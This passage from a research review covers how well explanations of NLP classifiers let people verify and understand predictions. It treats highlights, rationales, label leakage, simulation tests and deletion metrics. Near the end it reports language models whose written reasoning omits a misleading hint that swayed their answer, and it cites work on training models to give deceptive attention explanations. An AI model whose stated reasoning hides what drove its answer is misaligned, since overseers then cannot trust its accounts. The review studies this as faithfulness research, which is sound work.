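Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether highlights help people understand a classifier. Their 173 participants guessed whether a model would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence. Highlights appeared in the practice rounds but not in the test rounds. With a BERT classifier, people guessed correctly 57.1% of the time without highlights, 56.4% with highlights from LIME and 56.6% with highlights from integrated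 gradients. No explanation significantly improved the guesses.

Some explanations did help with the editing. Participants who saw no explanations lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the test rounds. Arora and colleagues also trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT, and participants who had practised with word weights and a list of telltale words from this model lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points.

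The fake-review task also shows that, for some labels, no passage lets a person check the prediction. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while BERT reaches 89.8%. The classifier may have learned that "my family" is more common in fake reviews, but a reader who sees the phrase highlighted still cannot confirm that the review is fake.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations in general improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. They list 29 experiments that tested whether people given AI advice and explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. People did so in all five experiments where the explanation allowed verification. They also did so in three others, but advice without explanations had worked as well. They did not in the remaining 21. The pattern is striking,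 but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known.

Their example of highlights that fail is a film review, the kind of text Pruthi and colleagues mainly test on. The highlighted text praises the special effects and the theme, and the AI labels the review positive. Further down, the reviewer calls the film terrible, so a reader has to see the rest of the review to know that the label is wrong. By contrast, a sentence from a trusted source that gives Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm the answer "Ulm". Evidence in Pruthi's sense should therefore work better for questions that a single passage can settle, such as whether a clinical note records a diagnosis, than for an overall verdict on a film.

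Highlights can also make people too trusting. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether language models had answered arithmetic and reading questions correctly. Some saw the model's written reasoning with key facts highlighted, others without highlights. The students who saw highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for the others. They recognised correct answers more often (84.5% against 78.8%) but spotted wrong answers much less often (54.8% against 72.2%).

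On these figures, highlights raise overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The sentiment classifier is right 93% of the time, so highlights would raise overall accuracy, but readers would still miss more of its errors than they would without highlights, and the purpose of evidence is to help them catch errors. According to *HoT*, Ramírez and colleagues found in 2019 that good highlights reduced the time and effort people needed for classification, while poor ones made them less accurate.

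The way an interface presents material can help people find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants looked for the wrong step in a model's reasoning and found it 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1% with ordinary text.

Another possible remedy is to show evidence for every candidate answer. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that recommends which of a maze's three exits is nearest. Showing only the path to the recommended exit does not help much, because the reader cannot compare it with the others. They predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help. Pruthi and colleagues' extractor can already mark the evidence in a review for "positive" and then for "negative", which might have exposed the error in the film-review example, but they have not tested this with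 readers.

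## Whether the evidence shows why the model decided as it did

A passage can let a reader check a label even if the passage did not influence the model's choice of that label. In Pruthi and colleagues' design, the classifier reads the whole document, and nothing ensures that the text the extractor marks caused the prediction.

The classifier might call "A horror movie that lacks cohesion" negative entirely because of the word "horror". The extractor would probably still mark "lacks cohesion", because training rewards it for matching the words people marked, not the classifier's reasons. The reader would then see a correct label with a good reason for it, and wouldn't learn that the classifier may also label positive reviews of horror films negative.

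The classifier and the extractor share one copy of BERT, but the evidence may still not explain the decision, because the classifier's output layer and the CRF use different parts of what BERT computes. BERT can represent both genre and complaints, so the output layer may rely on the genre while the CRF relies on the complaints. Some overlap is likely because the two are trained together, but Pruthi and colleagues did not measure it.

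The extracted evidence may not show why the classifier made its prediction. This is easiest to see when a user asks for evidence of a label the classifier did not choose. The extractor may find a convincing "negative" passage in a review that the classifier has called positive, but that passage cannot be the reason for a negative prediction, because there was none. The extractor finds evidence for the predicted label in the same way, so it may still find convincing support when the prediction is wrong, such as the critics' complaint in the favourable film review.

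Pruthi and colleagues say that their evidence will help users verify predictions, but they don't claim that it is faithful. They go a little further in one remark, where they suggest that evidence for each class could help "validate the model behaviour". Such evidence can show that a document contains support for a label, but not that the classifier used that support.

Mathematicians often verify a proof without understanding it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, cite Zagier's one-sentence proof about prime numbers, which many mathematicians can easily check but struggle to understand. Similarly, a reader can use a marked sentence to confirm that a label is correct without understanding why the classifier chose it.

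### When the label depends only on the selection

When a model extracts evidence first and then classifies from that evidence alone, as in the design of Lei and colleagues, the reader can see everything the classifier received. If it received only "lacks cohesion", the word "horror" cannot have influenced it directly. A model that classifies first and then extracts evidence does not offer this guarantee.

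However, the selector has read the whole document. Although the label depends only on the selection, the selector can choose the label itself and encode it in the selection, for example by picking a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. This problem is known as label leakage.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) develop this objection in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. They imagine a black-box classifier that reads the whole review. A selector then keeps the first word if the black box's verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a final classifier recovers the verdict from the selection. A reader would soon notice that these selections are odd. In a less obvious version, the selector keeps the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the verdict. These selections look like sensible explanations, although the black box still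 makes every decision. A single neural network could learn to act as both the black box and the selector.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a selection does not explain a prediction unless people also understand how the selector chose it. They compare the selection to the vector that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. The final layer receives only this vector, but researchers rarely treat the vector as an explanation.

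This argument shows that a selector could encode the answer, but how likely it is to do so depends on how it is trained. Lehman and colleagues train their extractor separately, on evidence marked by doctors, so training does not reward it for encoding the answer. The risk is greater when a selector and a classifier are trained together on labels alone.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable real selectors are. They trained the systems of Lei and colleagues and of Bastings and colleagues on single sentences from film reviews, then replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym. When the replacement left the prediction unchanged, the selection changed in about 23% of cases for the first system and 34% for the second. In the system of Bastings and colleagues, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one.

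Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would by guessing. These results show the selectors are hard to understand, but not that the selections are unfaithful, since the classifier may have used the new words each time.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a system should produce its rationale before its prediction, while Jacovi and Goldberg prefer rationales produced afterwards. Neither order guarantees that the rationale reflects how the model reached its prediction.

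### Attention as a clue to evidence

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) that attention can mislead people about what a model relies on. This might seem to count against the version of the evidence extractor that uses attention values as features.

It does not, because the CRF uses those values only as clues to which words people would mark. If the clues were poor, the CRF could learn from the marked documents to give them little weight, and comparison with human marks would expose any remaining errors. The extractor did almost as well with attention values as with BERT's full token vectors. The finding does count against the claim that the words with the most attention are the reasons for a prediction, but the evidence paper does not make that claim.

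### Testing explanations on a student

In a later paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measure how much an explanation reveals about a model by training a student to predict a teacher model's outputs on new documents. They compare the student to university applicants who study past admissions decisions to predict future ones. Applicants should predict better if the committee also gives its reasons, although a stock reply such as "We received far too many applications" would not help them.

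The measure is simulation accuracy, the share of new documents on which the student and teacher agree:

A(S, T) = E[ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the labels that the student and teacher give document x. The indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over new documents. The value of a set of explanations is the student's accuracy after training with them minus its accuracy after training without them. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, including the wrong ones.

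The student receives explanations only during training. If it also received them at test time, a code that revealed the teacher's answer would count as a perfect explanation. Such a code does not help a student that has to classify a new review without an explanation.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues tried two ways of using highlights to train a student. One trains the student's attention to match the highlights, as Zhong and colleagues did with human marks. The other reuses the evidence extractor's BERT and CRF design, but trains it on the teacher's highlights instead of human marks and does not give the CRF the label. If the highlights are informative, learning to predict them should also help the student predict the teacher's labels.

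In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews with an accuracy of 93.5%. Each method highlighted a tenth of the words in a review. The label code highlighted the first tenth for a positive prediction and the next tenth for a negative one. These are the results for students built on BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models in the study:

| Highlights during training | Simulation accuracy, attention training, 1,000 reviews | Simulation accuracy, BERT and CRF, 4,000 reviews |
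|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Label code | 82.8% | 93.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 96.0% |

Attention highlights helped most, while LIME's made little difference. Attention also did best with the BERT and CRF student, which matters because it might have an unfair advantage when the student learns by adjusting its own attention. It also helped a student network with no attention mechanism, raising its accuracy from 85.1% to 88.3% with 8,000 reviews. These results are compatible with the finding that attention can mislead, since a good average result for one teacher does not make attention reliable for every model.

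This test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because highlights could raise simulation accuracy by teaching the student to judge reviews well, without revealing much about how the teacher reaches its verdicts. A student that always gave the correct verdict would agree with the teacher about 93.5% of the time, because that is how often the teacher is correct. With 8,000 reviews and attention highlights, the BERT and CRF student agreed with the teacher 96.6% of the time, so it must also have learned to repeat some of the teacher's mistakes. Without highlights, it agreed 94.9% of the time.

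With people as the teachers and 600 training reviews, training the student's attention on human highlights also raised its accuracy, from 75.5% to 81.5%. The BERT and CRF student gained nothing from the highlights at 600 reviews and 1.4 points at 1,200. These highlights explain people's verdicts, so the result doesn't show that similar highlights explain a classifier's predictions. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues compared seven highlighting methods in the main experiment but didn't include the evidence extractor, so how much its highlights would help a student is unknown.

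They also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 60 film reviews, 40 of them with highlights, and guessed the model's prediction for the other 20. The model had misclassified half of the reviews, so participants could not do well just by judging the reviews correctly. Participants guessed right 68% of the time after training with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there was no sign that LIME or attention helped, though a study with only 30 people in three groups could easily have missed a modest benefit.

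*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites the difference between these results and the automated students' as a sign that the automated test does not reproduce a study with people. Arora and colleagues later found that explanations did not improve people's guesses even for a linear classifier, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues compared highlights only with other highlights, because a written explanation may convey a different amount of information. They note that the results may also depend on the student, so they recommend averaging over varied students and, where possible, checking the explanations with their intended users. Across different students and training methods, the rankings of explanations had an average correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1.

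The choice of test still matters for newer models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied the student-teacher test to language models that answer questions. Some explanations used a template to describe in sentences how important input words were. These seemed useful when a judge could read them while predicting the model's answers, but students trained on them did not show the same gains.

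### Deleting the highlighted words

Another way to test highlights is to change the input and see how the model's confidence responds. Let x be the document, e the highlighted words and ŷ the predicted label. In the version used by Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*, the two standard measures are:

sufficiency = p(ŷ | e) − p(ŷ | x)

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without e)

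Sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when it is given only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness is high if its confidence falls when those words are removed. Suppose a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. If its confidence is 80% when given only the highlighted words, "like acting is great", sufficiency is 0.1. If its confidence is 40% when given the remaining words, "I this movie. The", comprehensiveness is 0.3.

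But "I this movie. The" does not resemble the reviews the model was trained on. The model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because the missing words mattered to the original prediction. Such fragments are also easy to tell apart from real reviews, so a model's predictions on them can change a lot while its predictions on real reviews stay the same. Comprehensiveness then changes even though the explanation is no better or worse.

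Hsia and colleagues showed that, on film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights could rise from 0.18 to 0.89 with the predictions and explanations unchanged. Random highlights could reach 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored under ordinary conditions. They also found that EVAL-X, which other researchers designed to detect label leakage, could give high scores to explanations that merely encode the label. They conclude that neither set of measures is a suitable benchmark.

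The measures can also favour some methods even when nobody is trying to inflate the scores. In experiments by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, LIME ranked first on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, although it did little to help most BERT students. They attribute the ranking to the fact that LIME fits its linear model to texts with words removed, which are much like the inputs these measures use.

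A low score is also hard to interpret. When Hsia and colleagues removed the 10% of words with the most attention, their film-review classifier was still, on average, 81.8% confident in its original prediction. A long review often makes the same complaint several times, so deleting one instance may not change the prediction even if the classifier used it. Deleting the evidence that Pruthi's extractor marks would therefore not show whether that evidence was faithful.

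Training on human marks may reduce faithfulness. Sun compared highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of longer passages. The pairs of passages did best on most measures, but Sun found a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human marks.

### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The model can still use the whole question when it answers, so the answer may depend on things the reasoning leaves out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. Asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no and wrote that the two are in different hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually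 answered no again, but wrote that the comparison means little between continents. By their criteria, such inconsistency affected 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, all from 2024 or 2025. Consistent answers do not prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the test examines only what models write.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. Such percentages depend on how they are measured. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that estimates of faithfulness varied with the classifier that judged the reasoning, although the ranking of the models was stable. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual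 and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to improve on one measure of faithfulness at a time. Among four measures that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second.
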